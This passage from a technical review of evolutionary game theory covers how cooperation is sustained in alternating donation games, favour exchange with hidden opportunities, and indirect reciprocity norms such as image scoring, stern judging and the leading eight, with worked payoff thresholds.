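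These figures assume that players know everyone's average earnings when they choose whom to imitate. When players compared only what each had earned in the last round, cooperation fell to 37% and 51%. A player who never helps then looks successful whenever its last partner forgave it, so the population must forgive less than half the time to keep others from imitating that player, however large the benefit. Remembering two or three recent interactions was enough to bring cooperation close to its original level.

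A strategy can be open to invasion and still do well in the long run. Park and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who started out never helping, then imitated successful players and sometimes tried random new strategies. Cooperation was almost equally common under alternating and simultaneous moves when players made no mistakes, but it was consistently less common under alternation when 2% of moves were mistakes, especially if the benefit of help was moderate. The strategies that sustained cooperation matched the theory. Players almost always returned help, and they restarted it about two thirds of the time after both had withheld it.

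Zagorsky and colleagues found a more lasting form of cooperation when they allowed only 26 simple rules with no deliberate randomness. At b = 3, 77% of their runs from random starting mixtures ended in a stable mixture in which Forgiver made up 82.6% of the population. Another 18% ended with grim trigger and 5% with nobody helping. The share of runs ending in a mixture where Forgiver was the most common strategy was only a third at b = 2 but 93% at b = 5.

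This is consistent with Park and colleagues' result. Tit-for-tat earns 178.1 against Forgiver, more than the 174.8 that Forgiver earns against itself, so it can invade. But tit-for-tat does badly against itself, so it stays rare. Similarly, a few win-stay, lose-shift players exploit players who always help, which keeps the number of those helpers down. The alliance depends on the small set of available rules, and Zagorsky and colleagues attribute its stability partly to that restriction.

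### Irregular turns, short games and longer memories

Turns are rarely as regular as these models assume. Park and colleagues let the other player move next with probability s. Turns strictly alternate when s = 1, and a coin toss decides who moves next when s = 0.5. When turns were irregular, players still used rules like generous tit-for-tat and stochastic firm-but-fair, but other rules displaced them more easily. Cooperation evolved most readily under strict alternation, which fits with the equilibrium threshold for δ being higher when a coin toss picks the donor.

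Cooperation also rarely evolved in games that lasted fewer than about ten turns per player. This requirement is much stricter than the equilibrium threshold, which at b = 3 is δ = 1/3, or an average game of only 1.5 moves. But that threshold only determines whether two players who already cooperate will continue. In the simulations, reciprocators first had to spread among players who never helped them, and short games gave reciprocators little time to recover their losses to such players.

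Longer memories do not obviously make cooperation more stable. Park and colleagues examined the 65,536 deterministic rules that depend on each player's last two moves. Several cooperative rules were evolutionarily stable when players moved simultaneously, but when they took turns, only never helping was stable over a wide range of conditions. Cooperation was still about equally common in both versions, because it also depends on how quickly cooperative rules return after a collapse.

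A more recent approach follows evolution through very small changes in strategy instead of random jumps. For simultaneous moves, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, show that all resting points inside the space of strategies are equalizers. Under alternation, Balabanova and colleagues find that two quantities never change as the population evolves:

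(1 − p)² + r² and (1 − x)² + m²

The starting strategy therefore limits which strategies a population can reach through small changes. Suppose everyone begins by tossing a coin in every situation, so that all four numbers are 0.5 and the first quantity is also 0.5. If the population reaches p = 1, where mutual help always continues, r must be √0.5, or about 0.71. Small changes can never turn these players into tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat players, who have r = 1. The calculation assumes an endless game without mistakes. Balabanova and colleagues conjecture that the difference between alternating and simultaneous games shrinks as players' memory grows, because the partner's latest move then matters less.

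### When withholding also shrinks the next gift

The benefit b has been constant so far, but it can also depend on the players' past actions. In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) let two players take turns in an environment that is either rich or poor. Helping always costs 1, but it gives the partner 2 in the rich state and 1.5 in the poor one. Mutual help keeps the environment rich, and withholding help makes it poor for the partner's next move.

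In evolutionary simulations, players cooperated 48% of the time in this changing environment, compared with 28% when the environment was always rich and 13% when it was always poor. A player who withholds therefore risks retaliation, and even a partner who does help will have less to give.

If the benefits of receiving help in the rich and poor states differ by more than the cost of helping, c, a player loses by withholding help even when the partner always helps. Suppose helping costs $1 and gives the recipient $4 in the rich state and $2 in the poor one. A player who withholds once saves $1 but receives $2 less on the next move, when the state is poor. Always helping is then an equilibrium, which is impossible when the benefit b is fixed. The incentive resembles the one in Mazzolini and Celani's food-sharing model, where a selfish division leaves the partner unable to provide.

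Sun and colleagues also compared this game with a simultaneous version, keeping the average chance that the environment stays rich after one player helps and the other withholds the same in both. Taking turns generally reduced cooperation, even though players made no mistakes. When players take turns, the environment can change between their moves, so a player who withholds may escape part of the damage and leave more of it to the partner. The exception was an environment that reacted mainly to the latest move, where withholding after the partner helped always made it poor, and helping after the partner withheld had a low or moderate chance of making it rich.

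### Controlling the partner's payoff

Some strategies fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson discovered a large family of them for games with simultaneous moves, and McAvoy and Hauert proved that they also exist in donation games with strict or random alternation. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) derives a similar result for Frean's version of the game.

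Simple examples depend only on the partner's last move. Suppose helping gives the recipient b = $3 and costs the giver c = $1, in an endless game without mistakes or discounting. A player returns each gift with probability 5/7 and never helps after its partner has withheld. If the partner always helps, the player earns $3 − $0.71 = $2.29 per pair of moves, while the partner earns $2.14 − $1 = $1.14. If the partner helps half the time, both amounts halve. The player always earns exactly twice as much as its partner, and the partner still does best by helping every time.

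An extortionate strategy returns only some of a partner's gifts. It works against a partner who adapts to it, but two extortioners each return less than they receive, so help dies out and both end up with nothing. McAvoy and Hauert note that such strategies do poorly in evolving populations, though they can be stable if extortioners recognise each other.

A player using a generous strategy in this sense accepts a larger shortfall than its partner, measured against the $2 each would earn from full cooperation. Suppose the player always helps after its partner helps, and helps two times out of seven after its partner doesn't. If the partner helps half the time, the player earns $0.86, which is $1.14 short of $2, and the partner earns $1.43, which is $0.57 short. The player's shortfall is twice the partner's however often the partner helps. The partner earns more than the player unless both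 cooperate fully, but it still does best by always helping.

The amount of forgiveness sets the ratio:

| Chance of helping after a lapse | Effect on payoffs |
|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | Both players fall short of $2 by the same amount |
| 2/7 | The player's shortfall is twice the partner's |
| 2/3 (the safe limit) | The partner always gets $2, and the player bears the whole shortfall |

At two thirds, the strategy is both a generous tit-for-tat and an equalizer. The partner no longer loses by withholding, and this weakness lets other strategies drift into a population of generous tit-for-tat players. McAvoy and Hauert note that generous strategies do much better in evolving populations than extortionate ones.

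Payoff control also requires future rounds to carry enough weight. Ichinose and Masuda (2018, *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*) find that equalizers exist in simultaneous donation games only if δ is at least c/b, the same threshold at which grim trigger sustains help.

### Keeping account of favours owed

All these rules assume that a player can see whether its partner withheld help. But often only the donor knows whether it had a chance to help. Someone who hears of a job that would suit a friend may keep quiet, and the friend will never know. In 2001, Markus Möbius introduced a model of this problem in which opportunities to do favours arise at random and only the potential donor sees them.

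Suppose two players each have a chance to help in a quarter of all rounds, never both at once, so neither can help in half of them. A partner who helps at every chance will still give nothing in five successive rounds about 24% of the time. A player who punishes every round without help will soon end the relationship, but never punishing gives the partner a reason to hide its chances to help.

Players can track favours with chips so that they don't have to judge whether a silent partner is hiding an opportunity to do one. Whoever does a favour receives one chip from the partner, and a player without chips gets no favours until it earns one. A player who hides an opportunity is not accused of anything but earns no chip.

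Some worthwhile favours go undone because the player who needs help has no chips. If there are n chips in total and both players are equally likely to need help, each possible division of the chips is equally common in the long run, so the players miss 1/(n + 1) of their opportunities. Adding chips reduces this waste but weakens the incentive to help, because a player who already has many chips gains less from earning another.

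With one chip, the player without it has to decide whether to reveal an opportunity. Let D be the difference in value between having the chip and not having it, and let q be each player's chance of an opportunity in a round. Then

D = q(b + c)/[1 − (1 − 2q)δ]

The player reveals the opportunity if δD is at least c, which gives

δ ≥ c/[c + q(b − c)]

For b = $3, c = $1 and q = 0.25, the threshold is 0.67. The same calculation for larger numbers of chips gives:

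| Chips in total | Share of favours missed | Required δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.94 |

Patient players can let many favours go unreturned before repayment is due, so they miss few, while less patient players have to settle more often. The minimum discount factor δ for the one-chip strategy is the same as for grim trigger when everybody can see every opportunity. Keeping opportunities private does not raise the minimum δ here, but near that minimum it makes the players miss half of the possible favours.

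The number of favours a chip is worth can vary. Hauser and Hopenhayn, in *Trading Favors*, let this exchange rate depend on how much each player is already owed, and let credits gain or lose value over time. The example with several chips suggests why a variable rate can help. The player closest to holding all of them has the least reason to do another favour, so it may need the promise of more than one in return. An earlier version, Hopenhayn and Hauser (2004), finds that in the best equilibrium of this kind, the exchange rate between current and future favours varies systematically with the history of favours. The players also have no wish to renegotiate the arrangement later, unlike two players under grim trigger.

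*Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) studies a related game in which a player who trusts its partner cannot tell whether the partner was able to repay. Players are willing to trust only if the partner then owes them a favour, to be returned immediately or later. Letting the amount owed shrink after uneventful periods works better than a simple exchange of favours with a fixed debt. In some settings, an occasional punishment that hurts both players equally sustains even more cooperation. A relationship may also begin with a honeymoon period, before the players start keeping track of favours.

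The hidden information may instead be the cost of helping. In the game studied in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, a favour is worth doing only when its cost is low, and only the donor knows the cost. A donor who declines may be avoiding a wasteful favour or pretending that the cost is high. Always helping would be wasteful, so the players need a rule that lets a donor decline sometimes without making it profitable to decline every time.

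## Reputation and help among strangers

Keeping track of favours works only if the same two players keep meeting. If players alternate between the roles but meet a new partner every round, a player who donates in one round depends on a stranger for help in the next.

If this stranger knows nothing about the player's past, helping cannot affect what the player receives later. It costs c and brings nothing back, so withholding is the better choice at every δ. (The recipient who went without does know what happened, and could take it out on others. In a small group this might eventually come back to the player who started it, but in a very large population the chance is negligible.)

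If everyone can see everyone else's past actions, the stranger can respond as an old partner would, and the threshold for δ is again c/b. This is indirect reciprocity, in which third parties return the help.

### How much strangers need to know

Between these extremes, let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that donors help anyone they know nothing about. A recipient with a good name then always gets b, and one with a bad name gets it with probability 1 − q. A good name is worth qb in the next round, so helping pays if

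δqb ≥ c, or q ≥ c/(δb)

For players who do not discount the future, this becomes the rule Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998, that q must exceed c/b. With c = $1 and b = $5, donors must know the reputation of more than one recipient in five. At δ = 0.5, they must know at least two in five.

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, derive the same rule for a population in which observers may not know the recipient's reputation either. They show that everyone receives help only if donors treat unknown recipients as good, which they compare to the presumption of innocence. Donors who refused to help unknown recipients would have the same incentive to protect their own reputations, but a share 1 − q of recipients would get no help.

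Information can also be missing because nobody saw what a donor did. Kim and Murase find that if the donor keeps their old reputation in such cases, the missing information makes no difference to players who value future payoffs as much as present ones. When observers see one act in four, each act is a quarter as likely to change a player's reputation, but the new reputation lasts four times as long.

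With discounting, the two effects no longer cancel. Let q now be the chance that others see an act, and v the value of a good name compared with a bad one. The name matters in the next round and, if nobody sees the player's next donation, continues to matter after that:

v = δb + δ²(1 − q)v

Helping pays if qv is at least c. With the same $1 and $5, the threshold for δ is 0.59 if others see one act in four and 0.20 if they see every act. The threshold is 0.80 if donors see every act but know the reputation of only one recipient in four.

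### Scoring by acts alone

Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model used a rule called image scoring. In its simplest form, a player who helped last time is good and a player who withheld is bad. Donors help good recipients and withhold from bad ones. The rule breaks down over three donors:

1. A withholds help from a recipient with a good name. Observers mark A as bad.
2. B is the next player to meet A as donor. B follows the rule and withholds. Observers see only that B gave nothing, so they mark B as bad too.
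3. C meets B as donor and withholds. C now has a bad name as well.

B saved $1 by punishing A but then lost the $5 that C would have given, so B would have been $4 better off helping A. Players who help everyone therefore earn more than players who follow the rule, and they become more common. Once they are common, players who never help lose little and can spread. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) call this sequence the "scoring dilemma" in *Emergence of fairness behavior driven by reputation-based voluntary participation*.

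Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, state the flaw more generally. The recipient's image has no effect on the donor's future, so a donor is willing to help some recipients and not others only if helping and withholding are equally good for the donor.

Mistakes make matters worse, because a donor who refuses to help a player with a bad name gets a bad name too. If observers occasionally assign the wrong label, half of all players have a bad name in the long run, however rare the errors. Tit-for-tat players who take turns have the same problem. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists showed that image scoring cannot stabilise help if donors sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

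One repair is to mark down a donor who withholds help only with probability c/b, which is one in five in the example. Withholding then saves $1 but carries a one-in-five risk of losing $5, so a donor is equally willing to help or to withhold and has no reason to avoid punishing. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) classes this rule among the "equalizers". Like generous tit-for-tat, the rule is weak because other strategies can drift in.

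### Judging a donor by the recipient

Observers can solve B's problem by taking into account who went without help. The table shows how four rules judge a donor.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Withholds from a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Withholds from a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
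| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under simple standing, B keeps a good name after refusing to help A, so C helps B. B now saves $1 by punishing A and loses nothing. Under stern judging, B would also lose its good name by helping A. Under both rules, A can regain a good name on its next turn as donor by helping someone who has one.

Under shunning, B has a reason to withhold help from A but gets a bad name for doing so. As with image scoring, occasional wrong labels leave half the population with a bad name.

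Glynatsi and colleagues find that under simple standing and stern judging a good name is worth exactly b to players who do not discount. Each donation gives a player a new label, and between two donations the player has one turn as recipient on average. Helping therefore pays whenever b exceeds c, if nobody makes mistakes. Let μ be the chance that observers assign the wrong label, e the chance that a donor fails to give intended help, and ε the chance that withholding looks like helping. The condition becomes

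b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)]

If all three error rates are 5%, a benefit of $1.24 is enough to justify a cost of $1. At 20%, the benefit must be above $2.60.

Stronger punishment can make up for some missing information. Kim and Murase show that if donors can pay α to take β away from a bad recipient, instead of only withholding help, help is sustainable when q(b + β) exceeds both c and α. With c = $1, b = $2, α = $0.50 and β = $4, donors need to know the reputation of one recipient in six instead of one in two. This works because almost nobody has a bad reputation, so donors rarely have to punish. Where mistaken labels or failed attempts to help give many players a bad reputation, the cost of punishment can leave players worse off than if nobody helped.

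### The leading eight

A norm can also take the donor's own reputation into account. Donor and recipient can each be good or bad, so there are four possible encounters. A norm must specify what the donor should do in each encounter and how observers should judge each possible act, which gives 4,096 combinations. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined them in 2004 and found eight, known as the leading eight, under which almost everyone helps and no rare alternative way of acting earns as much.

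Under all eight norms, a donor who helps a good recipient earns a good reputation and one who withholds help earns a bad one, whatever the donor's previous reputation. A good donor who withholds help from a bad recipient also stays good under all eight. Each of the three remaining judgments can be either good or bad, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor withholds from bad recipient |
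|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (L1) | good | good | bad |
| Consistent standing (L2) | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing (L3) | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging (L6) | bad | bad | good |
| Staying (L7) | good | bad | bad |
| Judging (L8) | bad | bad | bad |

A bad donor who meets a bad recipient should help under the first two norms, where only helping restores a good reputation, and withhold help under the other six.

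Stern judging often did best in earlier evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it resists invaders better because players who break its rules lose more on average. They show that it tolerates no more errors than simple standing, which is stable under exactly the same conditions. Staying tolerates the widest range of errors of the eight, partly because players take longer to regain a good reputation under it, which makes that reputation more valuable.

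Sixteen other norms sustain full cooperation, but only if b is more than 2c. Under these norms, a bad donor regains a good reputation by withholding help once more, even from a good recipient. A player who withholds therefore loses b as a recipient but saves c a second time. This net loss of b − c must exceed the c the player saved at first. Never helping is also stable under any norm, because a good reputation is worthless if nobody rewards it.

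These norms do not prevent prejudice. *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023) adds players who treat every member of another group as bad and think badly of anyone who helps that group. These players can spread under the first six norms, particularly when one group is poorer and more often unable to help. The staying and judging norms resist them.

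Reputation also does little when sharing only transfers money between players. In the dictator game b equals c, so the condition b > c fails. Zhang and colleagues simulated this game under 256 norms for judging the dictator, and fair divisions never exceeded 34%. When recipients could, half the time, walk away from a dictator with a bad reputation, leaving both with nothing, 16 norms produced fair divisions more than 55% of the time. A bad reputation then costs the dictator money, much as a veto does in the ultimatum game.

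### How observers come to disagree

Everything so far assumes that players all agree on who is good and who is bad. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how they can disagree because they witness different events or because one of them misreads an event. Suppose A helped somebody, but observer D mistook it for a refusal. D now thinks A is bad, while observer E thinks A is good. B then decides whether to help A, and both observers see B's choice correctly.

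| B's decision | Simple standing: D's view of B / E's view of B | Stern judging: D's view of B / E's view of B |
|---|---|---|
| B helps A | good / good | bad / good |
| B withholds from A | good / bad | good / bad |

Under stern judging, D and E disagree about B whether or not B helps. They will then disagree about whoever meets B next, and so on, even if neither makes another mistake. Under simple standing, they agree again if B helps.

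*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that, when opinions are private, successful norms must count help for a bad recipient as good. Otherwise, a player who helps someone loses their good reputation with everyone who thinks badly of the recipient. Only four of the leading eight norms count such help as good when the donor has a good reputation. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which lets reputations take any value between good and bad, finds that how the eight norms judge this help also largely determines how quickly they recover from a single disagreement.

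In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues let each of the eight norms compete with players who always help and players who never do. Most of the norms failed to evolve, and those that did could not sustain full cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), Schmid names the three that still sustained some help: standing, consistent standing and staying.

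Counting help for a bad recipient as good cannot be the whole explanation, because simple standing does this and fails, while consistent standing condemns a good donor for it and partly succeeds. The last column of the table of eight norms suggests another reason, which is that the three survivors all condemn a bad donor who withholds help from a bad recipient. Under the four middle norms, a player who never helps can regain a good reputation just by meeting someone the observer considers bad. Judging also prevents this, but it condemns so many acts that its followers come to consider each other bad and stop helping.

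### Why some agreement is necessary

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, attribute these failures to how closely players' opinions match. If each act has only one witness, who tells nobody, B's own opinion of A gives B no clue to what the witness thinks of A, so B cannot protect its reputation by helping only some recipients. B should help everyone if a good reputation brings a large enough reward, and no one otherwise. Murase and Hilbe prove that no norm based on conditional help can be evolutionarily stable in this case. Some mixtures of strategies might still last. In earlier models, followers of simple standing coexisted with players who always help, though it is unknown whether a wider set of strategies could break up the mixture.

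Watching the same events does not guarantee that players will agree about one another's reputations. In Murase and Hilbe's model, all players see every act, but each independently assigns the wrong label 2% of the time. Under stern judging, disagreements spread until two players' opinions matched no more than half the time, and the norm was unstable however large the benefit of receiving help.

Under simple standing, if one observer considers a player good, there is about a 98% chance that another does too. The norm can then be stable, but when errors are rare, this requires b to be between c and about 2c. The upper limit exists because observers agree much less about who is bad. When a donor considers a recipient bad, about half of the other players consider that recipient good. If the donor withholds help, those players will think badly of the donor, an expected loss of b/2. When b is more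 than 2c, this loss exceeds c, so the donor does better to help everyone, and players who never help can then exploit the population. With c = $1 and b = $5, simple standing therefore works if opinions are public but fails in this private version.

### Gossip, institutions, tolerance and graded scores

Gossip can restore agreement about players' reputations. In a model by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues that Murase and Hilbe analyse, players first judge one another independently and then copy each other's opinions about third parties. Their formulas show that with c = $1, b = $5 and 2% of judgments wrong, stern judging is stable once gossip settles about 11% of disagreements. At that level, players would help only 56% of the time, compared with about 88% if gossip settled half of all disagreements.

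In this model, people share their opinions honestly and lose no payoff by doing so. Murase and Hilbe point out that sharing opinions may lower the sharer's payoff, which could weaken cooperation again. They also expect opinions to be harder to align in large groups, which may limit the size of a community that relies on reputation alone.

A public institution can go further by issuing one verdict that everyone accepts. Opinions then match completely, even when the verdict is wrong, so the results for public reputations apply again. An occasional wrong verdict does less damage than private disagreement because observers still agree on which refusals were justified.

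Tolerance is less promising among strangers than between regular partners. Schmid tested two forms of it in populations of 50. In the first, observers sometimes gave a good mark where the norm required a bad one. This acted as another source of private error, since one observer forgave an act that another condemned. In the second, donors sometimes helped recipients they considered bad, which benefited players who never help. The five norms that had failed still failed with either form. The only improvement came under staying, when donors gave help in about 8% of the cases where they would otherwise have withheld it.

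A different kind of leniency did better in *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*. Players formed opinions from their own experience or that of friends, and helping even when these opinions conflicted could keep cooperation high and stable. This leniency applies only when the evidence is mixed, whereas the random forgiveness that Schmid tested also benefits players everyone knows are selfish.

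In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose replacing the two labels, "good" and "bad", with graded scores. In the version Schmid describes, scores run from −5 to +5. A good act adds a point, a bad act subtracts one, and players treat anyone with a score of zero or higher as good. A player with a score of 4 remains good after one misunderstanding, so a single error usually doesn't change how others treat that player or start a chain of disagreements.

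With b = $5 and c = $1, standing, consistent standing and staying kept cooperation at around 85% even when observers misread one act in ten. Judging also did much better than before, with cooperation above 50%. The other four norms still lost to players who never help. An intermediate number of grades worked best.

### What a simple record can support

The better norms require a lot of information. To decide whether B was right to withhold help from A, an observer must know A's reputation, which depends on the reputations of the people A refused earlier, and so on. Clark and colleagues therefore ask what people can achieve when each person's record shows only how often they have withheld help.

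In this game, two strangers decide at the same time whether to help each other. Players get a mark for withholding help, and sometimes get one by mistake. Each helps only if both have fewer than K marks. This strategy is grim trigger with a tolerance set by K. If K is too low, mistakes soon exclude too many people, but if it is too high, players with clean records can withhold help several times before they lose anything. New players with clean records must also keep replacing old ones, since otherwise nearly everyone would eventually reach the limit.

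Let V be what a player loses by receiving one more mark, g the gain from withholding when the partner helps, and l the gain from withholding when the partner also withholds. Players must prefer to help a partner with a good record, so V must exceed g. They must also prefer to withhold from a partner with a bad record, although this adds a mark to their own, so V must be less than l. If mistakes are very rare, both are possible only if

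g < V < l

In the donation game, helping lowers the donor's payoff by c whatever the partner does, so g and l are equal and no value of V works. B faces the same problem under image scoring. A record of only the donor's acts cannot make the donor strictly prefer both to help good recipients and to punish bad ones.

Simple records work better when helping is cheaper if the other player helps too. Driving off a predator is an example, since it is much more dangerous to do alone. If cooperation gives each player one unit more than mutual withholding, Clark and colleagues find that tolerant trigger rules can sustain some cooperation among long-lived players with few mistakes when

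g < l/(1 + l)

The share of cooperators can then approach l/(1 + l), which is 71% for l = 2.5 and g = 0.5. Clark and colleagues suggest that such records could be useful for online ratings and credit. But when one player gives and the other only receives, observers also need some information about the recipient.

### Groups larger than pairs

In a group, a player may face good and bad partners at the same time and cannot help one without helping the other. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, using a public goods game. Each of three players decides whether to put $1 into a common pool. A factor R multiplies the pool, and all three share it equally. At R = 2, a contributor gets back 67 cents of its own dollar, so contributing costs 33 cents and gives each of the others 67 cents.

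Wei and colleagues looked for combinations of a norm and a way of acting that sustain contributions and resist every alternative way of acting when each kind of error occurs 2% of the time. They found 656 at R = 2, but only 128 remained at R = 1.1. They summarise the rule these 128 follow as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both partners have good reputations, and a good player may withhold without blame if exactly one partner is bad. The same principle did best in groups of four, and for pairs it reduces to the leading eight.

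A player with one good and one bad partner withholds from both, because contributing would support the bad partner too and bad players could spread. The 128 norms differ in how they judge most other situations, including those with two bad partners, but these differences matter little because such situations are rare while almost everyone is good. Of the 128, 24 remain stable even at R = 1.02, where a contributor loses 66 cents and the other two players gain only 68 cents between them.

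Cooperation is less certain to recover from a crisis in groups than in pairs. In pairs with public reputations, a given norm leads the population to the same share of good players whatever the starting share. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations have a second stable state in which almost everyone is bad and almost nobody contributes. When good players are scarce, bad players under these norms have trouble regaining a good reputation because they rarely meet two good players at once. If errors or an invasion by selfish players push the share of good players below a tipping point, that share keeps falling even though everyone still follows the norm that had sustained cooperation.

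## When generous and selfish equilibria exist side by side

A population whose members meet in pairs can get stuck without cooperation, just as groups can. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can sustain help if δ is at least c/b, but never helping is also an equilibrium at those values. The number of players who already reciprocate largely determines which equilibrium the population reaches.

### Three kinds of coexistence

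Coexistence can mean that sharing and withholding are both equilibria for the same b, c and δ, although any one population settles on only one at a time. This happens for a limited range of δ in the food-sharing model and for every δ ≥ c/b in the donation game.

Coexistence can also mean that generous and selfish players persist together in one population. In Zagorsky and colleagues' alternating game with mistakes, some populations at b = 2 and c = 1 settled on a stable mixture of Forgiver, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Grim trigger soon stops helping for good in a game with mistakes. When mistakes were so rare that a match seldom contained more than one, players who always help could invade a population of grim players, and the two types then persisted together.

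A third possibility is that one player shares while its partner does not, as under exploitation in the food-sharing model. In the donation game, this cannot be an equilibrium, because a player who gives and never receives could stop giving and earn zero instead of losing money. But unequal giving can be an equilibrium under the folk theorem if the players are patient enough. With c = $1 and b = $5, a player who gives on every turn breaks even if the partner returns one gift in five, so the partner can withhold on almost four turns out of five.

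### How many reciprocators it takes

Patience cannot remove the selfish equilibrium, because it only adds weight to later rounds, in which a lone helper receives nothing. But it does reduce the number of tit-for-tat players, or reciprocators, needed to make reciprocating worthwhile. Suppose everyone in a population is either a reciprocator or a withholder, who never helps. Players meet at random, take strict turns within each match, and are equally likely to go first. The table shows a player's expected payoff from one match, with dollar amounts for c = $1, b = $5 and δ = 0.5.

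| Player | Against a reciprocator | Against a withholder |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | (b − c)/[2(1 − δ)] = $4.00 | −c/2 = −$0.50 |
| Withholder | b/2 = $2.50 | $0 |

A reciprocator paired with a withholder gives one gift and then stops if it goes first. If it goes second, it sees the withholder give nothing and never starts. Averaged over the two orders, the reciprocator gives half a gift.

If x is the share of reciprocators, reciprocating pays at least as well as withholding when

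x(b − c)/[2(1 − δ)] − (1 − x)c/2 ≥ xb/2

which simplifies to

x ≥ c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)]

The payoffs for simultaneous moves in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) are exactly twice those in the table, so the critical share is the same.

| δ | Reciprocators needed (b = $5, c = $1) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2.8% |

If players copy whoever earns more, a population above the critical share moves towards universal reciprocity and one below it moves towards universal withholding. A population exactly at the critical share stays there only until chance pushes it away, so the two types do not persist together. The outcome depends on the starting mixture in the same way in the reputation model of the ultimatum game, where the two types are fair players and "offer low, accept low" players.

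### From possible to favoured

At δ = 0.3, sharing is an equilibrium because a reciprocator among other reciprocators has no reason to change, but a player who expects half of its partners to be withholders does better to withhold. Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the better choice against an even mix of the two strategies. Reciprocity is risk-dominant when its critical share is below one half. Setting the formula for x equal to 1/2 and solving for δ gives a threshold of 2c/(b + c), or 0.33 in the example.

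The hardest case is a single reciprocator in a population of withholders. In an infinitely large population it is certain to fail, because it almost never meets another reciprocator. In a finite population, its strategy can survive by chance until reciprocators are common enough to do well. A rule that has no effect on payoffs would spread from one player to a whole population of N players with probability 1/N, so selection favours a rule if its probability of doing so is higher than 1/N.

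Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues prove the "one-third law" in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. In a large population where payoffs only slightly affect reproduction, selection favours the newcomer when its critical share is below one third. For reciprocators, this requires δ to exceed 3c/(b + 2c), or 0.43.

The law also implies that a single withholder among reciprocators takes over more often than it would by chance if the reciprocators' critical share is above two thirds. *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) therefore lists four conditions for reciprocity, each stricter than the one before. The last column of the table gives the thresholds when a coin toss picks the donor in every round.

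| Condition | Critical share below | δ must exceed | b = $5, c = $1 | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity is an equilibrium | 1 | c/b | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Selection opposes a lone withholder | 2/3 | 3c/(2b + c) | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Reciprocity is the safer bet | 1/2 | 2c/(b + c) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Selection favours a lone reciprocator | 1/3 | 3c/(b + 2c) | 0.43 | 0.60 |

(At δ = c/b exactly, reciprocity is still an equilibrium, but withholding pays just as well.)

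Under strict alternation, reciprocity is the safer bet when δ exceeds 2c/(b + c). When a coin toss picks the donor, the same formula gives the minimum δ at which help can be sustained at all, because a donor may have to wait longer for a return. Random roles also double the critical share, since a reciprocator may give several times before its partner has a turn and reveals that it never helps. Reciprocity is then the safer bet only when δ exceeds 4c/(b + 3c).

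The one-third law assumes a large population. In a small one, giving puts the giver at a disadvantage because the recipient is a competitor who makes up a noticeable part of the population. At δ = 0.5, selection favours a lone reciprocator only in populations of more than 20, but at δ = 0.9 three players are enough. Very large populations can also be unfavourable, because selection removes rare reciprocators before they can pass the critical share by chance, unless the effect of payoffs on reproduction is extremely weak. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues conclude that populations of intermediate size are best for starting cooperation.

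Even when selection favours a reciprocator, it usually fails to take over a population of withholders. In one calculation for a population of 100 withholders, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a probability of 0.013 that a single tit-for-tat player takes over. This is higher than the 0.01 expected under neutral selection, but about 77 such players still have to appear, on average, before one succeeds.

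### The same thresholds for reputation

Nowak finds the same three conditions for help among strangers, with the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, q, in place of δ. Each player in a pair is donor once and recipient once. A reciprocator helps unless it knows that the other player is a withholder. Two reciprocators earn b − c each. When a reciprocator meets a withholder, it fails to recognise the withholder with probability 1 − q, so on average it loses c(1 − q) and the withholder gains b(1 − q). Reciprocating pays if

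x(b − c) − (1 − x)c(1 − q) ≥ xb(1 − q), or x ≥ c(1 − q)/[q(b − c)]

With c = $1 and b = $5, reciprocity is again an equilibrium once donors know 20% of reputations. It becomes the safer choice at 33%, and selection favours a lone reciprocator in a large population once donors know 43%. If they know only 30%, reciprocators must make up 58% of the population before they earn more than defectors.

Unlike image scoring, this version assumes that players who turn away a known withholder keep their good name.

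### How sharing gets started

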